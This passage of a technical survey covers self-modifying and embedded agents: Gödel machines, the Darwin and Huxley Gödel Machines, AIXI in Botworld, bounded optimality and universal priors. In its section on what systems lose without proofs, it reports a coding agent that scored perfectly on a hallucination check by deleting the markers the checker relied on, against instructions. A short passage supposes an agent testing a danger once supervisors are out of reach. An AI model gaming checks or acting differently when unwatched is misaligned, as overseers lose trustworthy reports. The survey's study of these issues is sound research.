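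Schmidhuber's closest reply is his general point that the machine makes a rewrite only after proving it useful for all the later rewrites that depend on it, so the obstacle doesn't refute the global optimality theorem. But Löb's theorem is a reason to doubt that the machine can often prove this, and the optimality theorem could be true of a machine that almost never rewrites itself.

The seriousness of this problem depends on the rewrite. It doesn't arise if the machine deletes its proof searcher and presses a lever, because there are then no later proofs to trust. A rewrite that doubles the speed of the searcher may be harder to justify. The machine relies on the same axioms whether it switches or not, but finding the same rewrites sooner is an advantage only if they are beneficial. If the machine can't rule out that some of them are harmful, it may not be able to prove that a faster searcher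 is better. Even Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof may therefore need an additional assumption.

Later research has found ways around the obstacle in restricted settings. Fallenstein and Soares had shown, according to *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014), that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove some basic facts about their environment. The paper then proves that environments modeled as causal graphs (networks of causes and effects) with a specific structure meet this condition. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about their own beliefs, and presents two logics that avoid this.

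Another approach drops the requirement for proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and they sketch tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. The utility of Schmidhuber's standard machine is also an expected value, but the machine doesn't reason probabilistically in this sense, because it still needs an ordinary proof before each rewrite. He mentions a version for unreliable hardware, in which no theorem is certain and each statement is true only with some probability. That version is closer to the agents Demski and colleagues study, but Schmidhuber only outlines it, and his optimality proof is for the standard machine.

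## Attempts to build a Gödel machine

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber tried to build a Gödel machine that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Their first paper on this work was *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), and a second followed in 2012. Later systems also rewrite their own code, but they judge a rewrite by testing it.

### Sleight: a language for programs that inspect themselves

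Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Steunebrink about the project in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. Steunebrink's design adds a scheduler that divides time between the problem solver and the proof searcher. The proof searcher may also rewrite the scheduler.

Most modern languages hide a running program's internal state, so Steunebrink wrote a system called Sleight. It translates programs from Scheme, a small functional language, and runs them on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. A running program can read and change the virtual machine's registers, including the list of unfinished function calls and the values of all variables. Sleight stores code in variables, so a program can also rewrite its own source code. The program may break itself this way, but it can't crash the virtual machine.

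Steunebrink also wanted the program to choose when to inspect itself. Sleight divides its work into very small blocks and can interrupt a process between any two of them, or about 50 million times a second on a desktop computer. By default it pauses the process under inspection, because otherwise a program that read its own list of function calls would change the list by reading it.

If a program can change the interpreter that runs it, something else has to run the interpreter. Earlier designs were based on an imagined infinite tower of interpreters, each running the one below. Steunebrink objected that the meaning of a program would then have no foundation. A proof searcher needs that foundation because its axioms have to state what each instruction does. Sleight instead imitates the tower with a single interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states, without nesting interpreters.

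By October 2013, Steunebrink considered the problem of self-inspection solved, but the Gödel machine was unfinished. He was still encoding Sleight's rules of execution in a form that a program running on Sleight could reason about. Löb's theorem remained a possible obstacle. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would work on a running program that has limited resources and contains the prover itself. Provers are usually designed for objects that don't change during the proof. He didn't report any rewrite that the machine had proved useful.

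### The success-story algorithm: undoing changes that didn't help

In the 1990s, before he designed the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber had already developed a method that judges self-modifications by their results. His success-story algorithm lets a learning program change its own learning rules. At certain checkpoints it undoes changes that a lasting rise in the rate of reward has not followed. For a change made at time v, the rate at the present time t is

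(R(t) − R(v)) / (t − v),

where R(t) is the total reward up to time t. The rate since the first surviving change must exceed the average over the whole life, and the rate since each later change must exceed the rate since the one before.

Suppose a program earns 100 units in its first 1,000 steps and then makes change A. It earns 200 in the next 1,000 steps, makes change B, and earns 150 in the 1,000 steps after that. At step 3,000, its average per step is 0.15 since the start, 0.175 since A (350/2,000), and 0.15 since B. The algorithm therefore undoes B and keeps A.

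The reward rate since A includes the reward earned after B, so an early change gets credit for later changes that it made possible. A can pass one checkpoint and still fail a later one. But the program can detect a harmful change only by losing reward, and it can't distinguish a rise in reward caused by the change from one caused by the environment becoming easier.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, apply self-rewriting to coding agents. A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. Their system, DGM, starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing whole files. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

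1. Choose a parent from the archive at random, with a preference for agents that score well and have few working children.
2. Give a separate language model, OpenAI's o1, the record of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement.
3. Let the parent make this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. Test the child on 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more, and test the strongest agents on another 140. (This is the schedule for SWE-bench, the more expensive of the two benchmarks.)
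5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The weight of a parent with score α and n working children is

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves half the tasks, with four working children, has a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves 30 per cent, with no working children, has a weight of 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to become a parent.

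The agent can change its own Python code, which contains its instructions to the language model, its tools and the order of its working steps. Nothing in the process retrains the language models, and the agent can't change the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of reported problems in real Python projects, and hidden tests check whether the agent has fixed them. Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. After the system had produced 80 new agents on each benchmark, the best agents scored as follows on the subsets used for testing.

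| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The final agents could view selected lines of a file, replace a single passage and make several attempts at a task before choosing the best result. The successful line of descent on SWE-bench included two agents that scored worse than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

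In the most informative baseline, the starting agent makes every change. This baseline gains 19 points on SWE-bench, so at most 11 of DGM's 30 points come from agents becoming better at modifying agents. Some of that 11-point difference may be due to extra computing, since a full DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, while the baseline cost about $10,000.

The improvements carried over unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the final agent solved 59.5 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the agents from the Polyglot run, the starting agent scored 35.6 per cent and the final agent scored 36.8 per cent.

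### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

DGM assumes that an agent which scores well on coding tasks will also produce good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, question this assumption. Their system, HGM, comes from Schmidhuber's group at KAUST in Saudi Arabia. It takes the idea of a clade from the biologist Julian Huxley. An agent's clade consists of the agent and all its descendants, and HGM rates the agent by

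(tests passed in the clade) / (tests taken in the clade).

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests, and its two children pass 2 and 1 of 10. Agent B passes 4 of 10, and its children pass 6 and 5. A scores higher than B, but A's clade has a pass rate of 9/30, while B's has 15/30. DGM would favour A as the next parent, and HGM would favour B.

HGM also separates the creation of agents from their testing:

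1. Compare the number of agents with N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. If there are no more agents than this, create a new one. Otherwise, run another test. With 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents.
2. To create an agent, draw a random number for each existing agent from a distribution around its clade's success rate. The agent with the highest number modifies a copy of itself. Clades with few tests have wider distributions, so they still get chances.
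3. To run a test, make the same kind of draw from each agent's own results, and give the winner a single task. An agent that keeps failing soon stops using up tests.
4. When the budget runs out, return the agent with the best estimated success rate, after allowing for the uncertainty in each estimate.

As in DGM, the agents can rewrite their own code but not the language model, the tests or this search procedure.

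Wang and colleagues compared HGM with DGM and SICA, a 2025 system in which the best agent so far makes the next change, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). All three started with nearly the same agent as the original DGM experiments and had a budget of 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the changes and the cheaper GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, open models from the Qwen3-Coder series did both.

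| Method | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM solved 34 of 60 tasks and DGM solved 32, a difference too small to establish much. HGM's saving in time is clearer, though it comes partly from running tests and modifications in parallel. All the experiments, including those with the rival methods, cost about $5,000.

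Wang and colleagues measured how well each system's rating of an agent correlated with the best score later found among that agent's descendants. They left the most closely related results out of HGM's rating. On SWE-bench, the correlations were 0.78 for HGM, 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for DGM when agents with more test results counted for more, and 0.51, 0.44 and 0.41 when all agents counted equally. A good score is therefore a weak guide to good descendants, but HGM's advantage on SWE-bench depends heavily on the weighting. On Polyglot, its advantage was large with either weighting.

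In a longer run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, HGM raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues then tested the final agent on the SWE-bench Lite tasks that are not in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 40.1 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for the starting agent and 39.6 per cent for SWE-agent, a leading human design, with the same language model. The final agent solved one more task out of 207 than SWE-agent, which supports their claim of human-level design on this benchmark but does not show that it is better than human design.

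The starting agent for the longer run, which had only a tool for running commands, scored 53.2 per cent with GPT-5 mini, more than DGM's best agent had reached with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The task sets and time limits differ, but the comparison suggests that a newer language model can raise scores as much as weeks of self-modification.

### What a system loses without proofs

Schmidhuber's target theorem covers all later rewrites, whereas a test score measures only how one agent did on some tasks. HGM's rating takes descendants into account, but only those that already exist. Neither the DGM nor HGM can guarantee that the next change, or a later one, will be an improvement. The DGM's archive limits the damage from a bad change, because a child doesn't replace its parent.

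Chance also affects test scores. If an agent can solve half of all possible tasks, its score on a random sample of 60 has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Choosing the highest-scoring of many agents therefore favours lucky ones. DGM's best Polyglot agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the search, but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark.

An agent can also score well on a test without solving the problem the test is meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues ran DGM on a different problem, in which the language model falsely reports using a tool and invents the result. The program inserted markers whenever an agent really used a tool, and a checking function searched the model's text for these markers to detect invented results. After two modifications, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. The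 invented results were still there, but the checker could no longer detect them. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking function from the agents, and such cheating was more frequent when the function was visible.

A Gödel machine whose utility function counted markers would have the same problem. Relying on tests instead of proofs adds another, because a change can also pass a test by chance.

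Errors in the benchmark affect every score based on it. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had filtered it so that all its tasks would be solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, those that models often failed. Epoch AI (2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that at least 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks, or about 82, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark flawed in September 2026.

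Comparisons between agents with the same language model are probably more reliable than the absolute scores, since both agents are scored with the same faulty tests and their model was trained on the same problems. But a search that rewards passing tests may still select an agent because it passed a faulty one. The 2026 conference version of the HGM paper adds a result on SWE-bench-Live, which has newer tasks. The final agent solved 27.0 per cent of them, compared with 24.7 per cent for the previous leader. The final agent used a newer model, GPT-5.1 Codex mini, so its design may not explain the whole difference.

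### What a system gains

Zhang and colleagues argue that proof is impossible in practice for this kind of change. Whether a new testing tool helps a coding agent depends on how a particular language model reacts to it, and the same tool may hinder the agent in another setting. Nobody has axioms that would prove whether the tool helps, but running the agent on 60 tasks gives an estimate.

With testing, the designer's axioms also don't have to be true of the world. If a change relies on a false assumption, the mistake may show up in the score. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise either, because no agent has to prove that its successor reasons soundly. Above all, DGM and HGM have made many useful changes to themselves, while Steunebrink's project had reported none by 2013.

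### Whether the name still fits

Zhang and colleagues call the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) an attempt to realize a Gödel machine. They keep the name because the agent that solves the tasks also rewrites its own code, but they openly replace proof with experimental evidence. "Darwin" refers to the archive, in which variation and selection replace a single line of improvements.

Wang and colleagues have a more technical reason. They define an agent's clade-metaproductivity as the expected performance of the best agent in its clade when the budget runs out. They prove that a program which knew this value exactly could do what a Gödel machine does, under four assumptions:

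- Only the final agent's performance counts.
- Tests are repeatable and don't affect one another.
- Proofs cost nothing.
- Each modification costs one unit of a fixed budget.

Under these assumptions, a Gödel machine only has to decide whether to continue with the parent or the child, and the exact value shows which choice is better.

The theorem is correct but gives only limited support for calling HGM a Gödel machine. Its assumptions remove two difficulties of the original machine, which has a single life and must spend time on proofs. HGM also doesn't have the exact value, so it uses an average of past test results in place of the expected best future result, and no theorem limits the error.

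DGM and HGM resemble Schmidhuber's Gödel machine more in their self-rewriting than in optimality. Even their self-rewriting is narrower than in his design, which also lets the machine replace its proof searcher. DGM and HGM agents can improve how they carry out changes, but the procedure that scores the results is fixed. The case of the removed markers is a good reason to keep it fixed.

### Successors

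Some later systems make more of the self-improvement process editable. *Hyperagents*, a 2026 successor to DGM, lets the system change the procedure it uses to modify itself, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits Hyperagents with gains in several domains. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) includes Live-SWE-Agent in the same line of work. That agent changes its own tools while working on a task, instead of between rounds of testing. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), by Changzhi Liu and colleagues, continues the work on coding agents with a method called comparative evolution.

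## Agents whose computing takes place in their environment

AIXI exchanges actions and percepts with its environment but computes its actions outside it. AIXItl has the limits t and l, but its environment still waits for each action and can't affect the machine that computes it. A real agent would run on a computer that can overheat, break or be upgraded, and that other agents may inspect. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, compare the separation to dualism, the view that mind and body are distinct. They warn that an agent may take serious risks if it doesn't recognize that something outside it could alter its memory.

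### The precommitment game

Soares devised a game that an agent can win only by changing its own code. It takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots carry goods and run on small programmable computers. The player's robot starts in the left of two cells, carrying cargo worth $1. Another robot, Omega, starts in the right cell, carrying cargo worth $100. After five steps, the player receives the value of everything robots in the left cell are carrying.

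Omega is willing to drop its cargo in the third step if the player's robot is certain to drop its own at the same time. It can't check this by simulating a program as large as AIXItl, so it reads the first eight registers of the robot's computer and trades only if they contain a short, specific program that drops the cargo and then waits. To win, the player's robot has to move right, load this program into its registers, drop the $1 cargo, pick up the $100 cargo and return to the left cell.

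A small fixed program can do this every time, but AIXItl never can. When AIXItl runs on the robot's computer, it controls only the output register, and nothing it writes there changes the registers that hold its own program. More practice doesn't help, and neither would AIXI's unlimited computing.

The result does not contradict Hutter's theorem about AIXItl, even though the winning program's length and running time are far below any reasonable l and t. The theorem assumes that rewards depend only on the actions an agent sends. In this game, two robots could send the same actions and get different rewards because their registers differ. AIXI would correctly learn to predict that Omega never trades with it, but it loses because it lacks a necessary action.

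The game could be called unfair because Omega reads the player's code. Orseau and Ring show that once the environment contains the agent's code, there is for every reward-seeking agent an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent 1. AIXI is therefore not unusual in losing in some environment. Soares replies that his game doesn't single out AIXI, because Omega trades with any robot whose registers are right, and a robot that could read Omega's code and rewrite its own could work out what to do.

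His second game depends on detecting heat instead of reading code. Two players earn 2 points each if both cooperate. The first player can instead earn 3 by exploiting the second, but working out how takes a long computation that heats up its computer. If the second player defects, both earn 1. A cautious second player defects whenever it detects heat. As the first player, AIXItl produces this heat even when it would cooperate, because it runs its enormous set of programs in every cycle, so it earns 1 instead of 2.

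Soares agrees that AIXItl would win the first game from outside, by choosing which program the robot should run, but his point is that any agent people build will be inside the world. If AIXItl's output were connected to its own registers, it could rewrite its own program. The existing theorems would then no longer apply, since nothing guarantees that the rewritten program would still model its environment. Soares leaves open whether some variant of this kind could learn to win.

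AIXI could still serve as an ideal to compare real agents against. But the Legg-Hutter score also assumes that the agent and its environment are separate, so it doesn't directly apply to an agent whose code or heat affects its reward.

### An agent missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself is incomputable, so none of its hypotheses contains an exact copy of it. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic and a fictional defender, concludes that two identical AIXI agents could never fully understand each other. If an anvil destroyed one while the other watched, the survivor couldn't directly infer that an anvil would end its own thinking too.

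The dialogue is not quite right when it makes the same claim about AIXItl, arguing that AIXItl is too large for its own class of small programs. Hutter limits the length and time of candidate policies, but their ratings refer to all computable environments, including worlds that contain a copy of AIXItl. In practice, however, no candidate can run such a copy within t steps, because the copy needs up to 2^l times as long.

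The fictional defender replies that a program can reason about things it can't compute, as mathematicians do. If a hypothesis that treats the agent as part of the world predicts better, AIXI will give it more weight. The critic answers that such a hypothesis cannot predict better until it is too late. Suppose it takes 20 extra bits to add a rule to a program that all experience ends when the agent's body breaks. The longer program starts with about a millionth of the shorter one's weight, and as long as the agent has never died, both programs fit everything it has observed.

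Leike and Hutter's version of AIXI allows for environments that end, so the agent can represent death. The critic argues that the agent would consider death too improbable. The dialogue doesn't prove this, because it doesn't show that death needs an additional rule. For instance, if a program simulates the physics of the agent's camera, the images may stop when the camera breaks, even if the program has no rule about death.

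The defender also suggests punishing the agent whenever it approaches a danger. This may work for a robot that never needs to go near a cliff, but not for one that has to rescue climbers. The agent may also notice that punishments stop when its supervisors are out of reach, and then test whether the cliff is harmless.

### Predicting oneself as part of the world

Hutter has since co-authored *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which presents a theory in which the agent's hypotheses include the agent itself. The theory replaces environments, which receive actions and return percepts, with "universes", which generate both and so include the agent. The agent predicts its own next action as well as its next percept, much as Self-AIXI does, and it uses both actions and percepts to update its beliefs about the universe.

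These predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among the hypotheses, a condition called a grain of truth. Hypotheses limited to ordinary programs can't meet this condition when several incomputable agents share a world. Meulemans and colleagues add a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may also consult it. They prove that their universal agents then have a grain of truth and can predict one another consistently, without an endless series of predictions about predictions.

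Self-prediction also changes decisions, because an agent's own choice becomes evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own always expects to earn more by defecting. An agent that expects the other to make the same choice with probability c expects 3c from cooperating and c + 4(1 − c) from defecting, so it cooperates if c exceeds 2/3.

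The universal prior gives more weight to universes in which agents are copies of each other, because these have shorter descriptions. If an agent's program has 1,000 bits, describing two copies takes only slightly more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium in which each makes the best choice given its own beliefs. This doesn't guarantee cooperation, since those beliefs may not favour it.

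The theory corrects what the agent can believe about itself, but it does not limit how much the agent can compute. The universal version even requires the reflective oracle, which no ordinary computer can provide.

### Bounded optimality: the best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian started from the limits on computing resources in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), five years before Hutter presented AIXI. They observe that a chess program may be designed to find the right move eventually but take 10^50 times too long. They call this calculative rationality and consider it of little practical value.

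Another approach is to choose the best computation for each decision, taking its cost into account. But making that choice also takes computing, and it is often harder than the original decision. Russell and Subramanian therefore ask which program is best for a given machine and task environment. An agent that runs this program is bounded-optimal. In Orseau and Ring's notation, the best program is

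π* = argmax_{π ∈ Π_M} Σ_q p(q) · u(h(π, q)),

where Π_M is the set of programs that machine M can run, p(q) is the probability of environment q, h(π, q) is the history that π produces in q, and u is the utility of that history. If a program doesn't choose an action in time, the machine takes a default action.

Suppose a sorting machine receives one letter per second. If the program takes longer than a second, the letter goes into a default bin, which is right for 10 per cent of letters.

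| Program | Time per letter | Correct on this machine | Correct on one four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses the whole address | 3 seconds | 10% | 99% |
| Reads the postcode and town | 0.8 seconds | 92% | 92% |
| Reads only the postcode | 0.3 seconds | 80% | 80% |

If these are the only programs available, the first is bounded-optimal on the faster machine and the second on the slower one. The correct bin for each letter is the same on both machines.

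The limited resources are the machine's time and memory. The designer chooses the machine, and the environment determines how quickly the agent must act. Since a machine can run only finitely many programs, a best one always exists. Hutter could not guarantee that a best agent exists under AIXItl's time limit, because he compared agents after every possible history. Bounded optimality requires only the best average performance over one distribution of tasks.

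Russell and Subramanian show how to construct bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines, with an automated mail-sorting facility as an example. They also construct programs that meet a weaker, asymptotic standard under any real-time constraints. However, their definition of bounded optimality doesn't count the work of finding the best program, which the designer does. The agent and environment still interact only through actions and percepts, so nothing in the environment can read or change the program.

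### Space-time embedded intelligence

Orseau and Ring remove this last separation in two steps. They first put the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can then change them. In the second step, the environment also runs the code. Their final definition is

π* = argmax_{π_1 of at most l bits} V(π_1),

V(π_1…π_{t−1}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_1…π_{t−1}) · [γ_t · u(π_1…π_t) + V(π_1…π_t)].

Here π_1 is the agent's initial program, and π_t is what the environment has turned it into by step t. The function ρ gives the probability of each such change, u is the utility of the history so far, and γ_t is the weight of step t. AIXI's formula has a maximum for every future action, but this one has only one maximum, over the initial program. Everything the agent later does is part of what the environment computes, so the only choice is which program the programmers write at the start.

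Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change by the same local rule. With l = 100, the programmers can fill a 10-by-10 square. Utility is 1 at each step as long as a pattern in the square, the agent's "heart", is intact. Suppose moving patterns from outside hit the square with probability 0.3. A heart without a shield lasts 1,000 steps if nothing hits it and 100 steps otherwise, or 730 on average. If a design with a shield always lasts 900 steps, it is the better initial program.

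The environment sets the limits on computing time and on the agent's later size. Four choices remain for the designer:

- the maximum length l of the initial program, which Orseau and Ring describe as the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write;
- the utility function u, including which part of the world it evaluates, since the agent may drift away from its original cells;
- the weights γ_t, which determine how much the future counts;
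- the model ρ of the world, for which they suggest a universal prior adjusted to include everything people know.

The definition covers the precommitment game, because a program that rearranges its registers is one of the possible initial programs. But Orseau and Ring give no method for finding the best initial program, and with a universal prior for ρ, the programs' values are incomputable.

They say that AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine cannot predict that people will give them new sensors or better code. This seems too strict for the Gödel machine, whose hardware axioms let it plan its own upgrades, but it is fair for changes made from outside.

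MIRI's *New paper* (2014) says that Orseau and Ring's framework fits the real world better than the traditional one, but a self-modifying agent in their framework may still face the procrastination paradox or the Löbian obstacle.

### A small computation inside a larger one

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, derive the agent's resource limit from its being part of its environment. The environment is a universal computer in which every small part follows the same local rule, such as the cellular automaton Conway's Game of Life. The agent is an automaton that occupies a finite region of this environment. A finite region can hold only a limited number of internal states, so nobody has to set the limit.

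An agent with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 possible states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself, so it can't produce a pattern with a longer period. The environment may also need several steps to simulate one step of the agent, so the agent can't follow everything as it happens.

Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal for such agents, called interactivity:

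interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour),

where behaviour consists of inputs and outputs, and the second term is the length of the shortest program that prints the future behaviour when given the past. An agent that always does the same thing scores low because both terms are small. One that acts on coin tosses also scores low because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from experience.

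They state that an agent with capacity C can reach an interactivity of at least αC and at most C, apart from constants, where α is a fraction below 1. Their proof of the upper limit assumes that the agent produces all the behaviour, although the definition includes inputs. If the environment sent a million random bits and then repeated them, even a very simple agent would have an interactivity of about a million bits. The upper limit is therefore convincing only when the agent produces its own inputs.

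Lewandowski and colleagues tested this case with a neural network that saw only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. K is incomputable, so they instead compared the errors of a predictor that had stopped learning with those of one that continued. The difference was the network's score, and they trained the network to make it large. Linear networks sustained a high score, which rose considerably with more layers and slightly with wider ones. Networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, soon collapsed. The researchers acknowledge that instability in their training method may partly explain why the ReLU networks did worse. The experiment also tests how well networks keep learning, rather than whether the limit comes from being inside an environment.

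They prove that, under the approximate measure, an agent that stops learning is suboptimal. This follows largely from the goal itself, because the difference between the two predictors is zero once both have stopped learning. Another goal, such as keeping a heart pattern intact, might not require endless learning.

### Work budgets and the reuse of past computation

An agent with little computing time can save some of it by keeping earlier results. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, objects that AIXI's formula does not account for these savings. An environment with a short description may still take a lot of computation to predict, and AIXI can repeat that computation in every cycle without penalty.

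Sunehag measures the least work a system needs to reach a given level of performance, with a limit on how much extra information it receives. The levels it can reach with each amount of work are its "grasp" of the task. Suppose a system has to find a particular 20-bit string by testing candidates in order, and the right string comes last. It needs 1,048,576 tests without help, but only 1,024 if it receives the first ten bits. The extra information has to be limited because a long enough hint would contain the answer.

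A short stored program can save work as well. In one of Sunehag's examples, each cell in a row has the value 0 or 1, and at every step it adds the value of its right neighbour, with 1 + 1 = 0. Finding a cell's value after 1,024 steps takes 524,800 updates if done step by step. But the contributions of the cells in between cancel out, so the result is the cell's original value plus that of the cell 1,024 places to the right. A program that uses this shortcut only has to move along the row and add two numbers.

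Keeping such a program is worthwhile only if it saves more work than it takes to build and maintain. Suppose a program takes 1,000 units of work to build, saves 12 units per task and needs 2 units of upkeep per task. It makes up for the work of building it after 100 tasks. If it were useful only on tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and saved one unit each time, it would save 11 units over 1,024 tasks, while upkeep of even 0.1 units per task would take about 102. OOPS never discards a frozen program, whereas Sunehag's accounting includes storage, upkeep and the work of deciding what to keep.

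The limited resources are work, extra information and storage. Whoever makes the comparison sets the limits and decides what belongs to the agent. A chess program's library of opening moves, for example, may count as part of the program or as an outside resource. In Orseau and Ring's framework, by contrast, the environment determines how much computing the agent gets.

Sunehag proves that a finite search can select the stored routine that minimizes total work on a set of training tasks. The search runs each candidate alternately with a method known to finish, so a candidate that never stops can't block the search. The selected routine needs no more total work on these tasks than the known method alone. The routine may not save work on other tasks, and the search can take a lot of computation because it tries every routine up to a chosen length.

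## The charge that universal models favour no particular environment

AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, from a fair coin to a simulation of the whole physical universe. Critics object that a model this broad gives no reason to expect one world rather than another. The objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model that admits every computable environment owes its preferences among them to the reference machine.
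2. Nothing in the theory selects that machine.
3. The theory therefore doesn't determine which environment to expect within any practical span of time.

The conclusion is too strong for a predictor that only observes, but it is close to the truth for an agent that acts, as Hutter helped to prove.

### How much depends on the reference machine

Müller shows in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* how much the choice of machine can affect a string's probability. Take a string s of a million coin tosses. An ordinary universal machine, U_nice, almost certainly has no short program for s, so it gives s a probability of about 2^-1,000,000. Müller then defines a second machine, U_bad. If its input is 0, it prints s. If its input begins with a 1, it runs the rest as a program of U_nice. U_bad is universal, because it can run every program of U_nice by adding one bit to the program, but it gives s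 a probability of more than 1/2.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, does the same with environments. On his machine, the one-bit program 1 runs an environment of his choice, which therefore has a weight of 1/2. The programs for all other environments must begin with a long row of zeros. If the row has ten zeros, these environments together weigh less than 1/1,000. An agent that does perfectly in the chosen environment and earns nothing elsewhere has a Legg-Hutter score of 0.5. An agent that fails there and does perfectly everywhere else scores less than 0.001.

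The first premise is therefore right, except that a universal prior cannot give infinitely many environments equal weight, because its weights can add up to at most 1. Hibbard points out that on any machine, a finite number of environments determines almost all of an agent's score. A universal model always favours some environments, and the machine determines which ones.

Treating all environments alike would be no better. In their 1997 no-free-lunch theorem, David Wolpert and William Macready showed that all optimization methods do equally well on average over all finite problems. Hibbard proves a version for agents. His environments have a finite number of states and never return to an earlier one, and those with the same number of states have equal weight. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

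The proof pairs each environment with near copies of itself. Suppose the only rewards are 0 and 1. For every environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, there is another that differs only in giving 0 for that action in that state. The agent can reach the state only once, so it behaves the same way in both environments until then, and its reward for the action averages 1/2 across the two. This applies to every state and action. In such a collection of environments, an agent can learn nothing about the future from the past.

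Hibbard argues that the physical universe also never repeats a state, because of the second law of thermodynamics. If learning works in our world, it must be because the equal weights are wrong. Any useful model therefore has to favour some environments. (The speed prior favours those that are cheap to compute.)

### Why the machine matters less for prediction

By the invariance theorem, switching machines changes program lengths by at most a constant number of bits, c. The switch raises Solomonoff's limit on the total squared error by at most 0.35c, or about 104 for c = 300. If each observation doubles the odds in favour of the true hypothesis, 300 observations offset a bias of 300 bits.

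Even U_bad does little harm to a predictor. The predictor expects s at first, but the first bit that differs from s rules out the program that outputs s. From then on, the other programs have the same weights relative to one another as on U_nice. A machine is harmful when the right program is very long on it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that if every program is longer than m bits, a predictor is not guaranteed to make fewer than m errors. A guarantee with a constant of a million bits would be useless to someone who sees only a thousand observations.

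The reply that the constants become negligible as data accumulate is therefore right for passive prediction, provided there are enough data for the machine in question. Researchers in the field usually rely on this reply, and *Law without law* (2017) gives the invariance theorem as the standard reason for choosing a universal machine arbitrarily.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) turns this practice into a rule for a theory that uses algorithmic probability to predict what an observer will see. Only statements that hold for every universal machine count as predictions. This makes the choice of machine harmless, but the theory loses many predictions. For example, two reasonable machines may disagree about the next bit after a 50-bit string, and the theory then makes no prediction about that bit.

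Some results meet this standard. Meulemans and colleagues prove that on every machine, an agent's policy and its environment are related under the universal prior, and that for any chosen strength, some pairs are related at least that strongly. But the strength of the relation for a particular pair depends on the machine.

### Acting under a bad prior

No theorem gives a comparable guarantee for AIXI's actions. Leike and Hutter show this with two universal priors that each give every computable environment positive weight.

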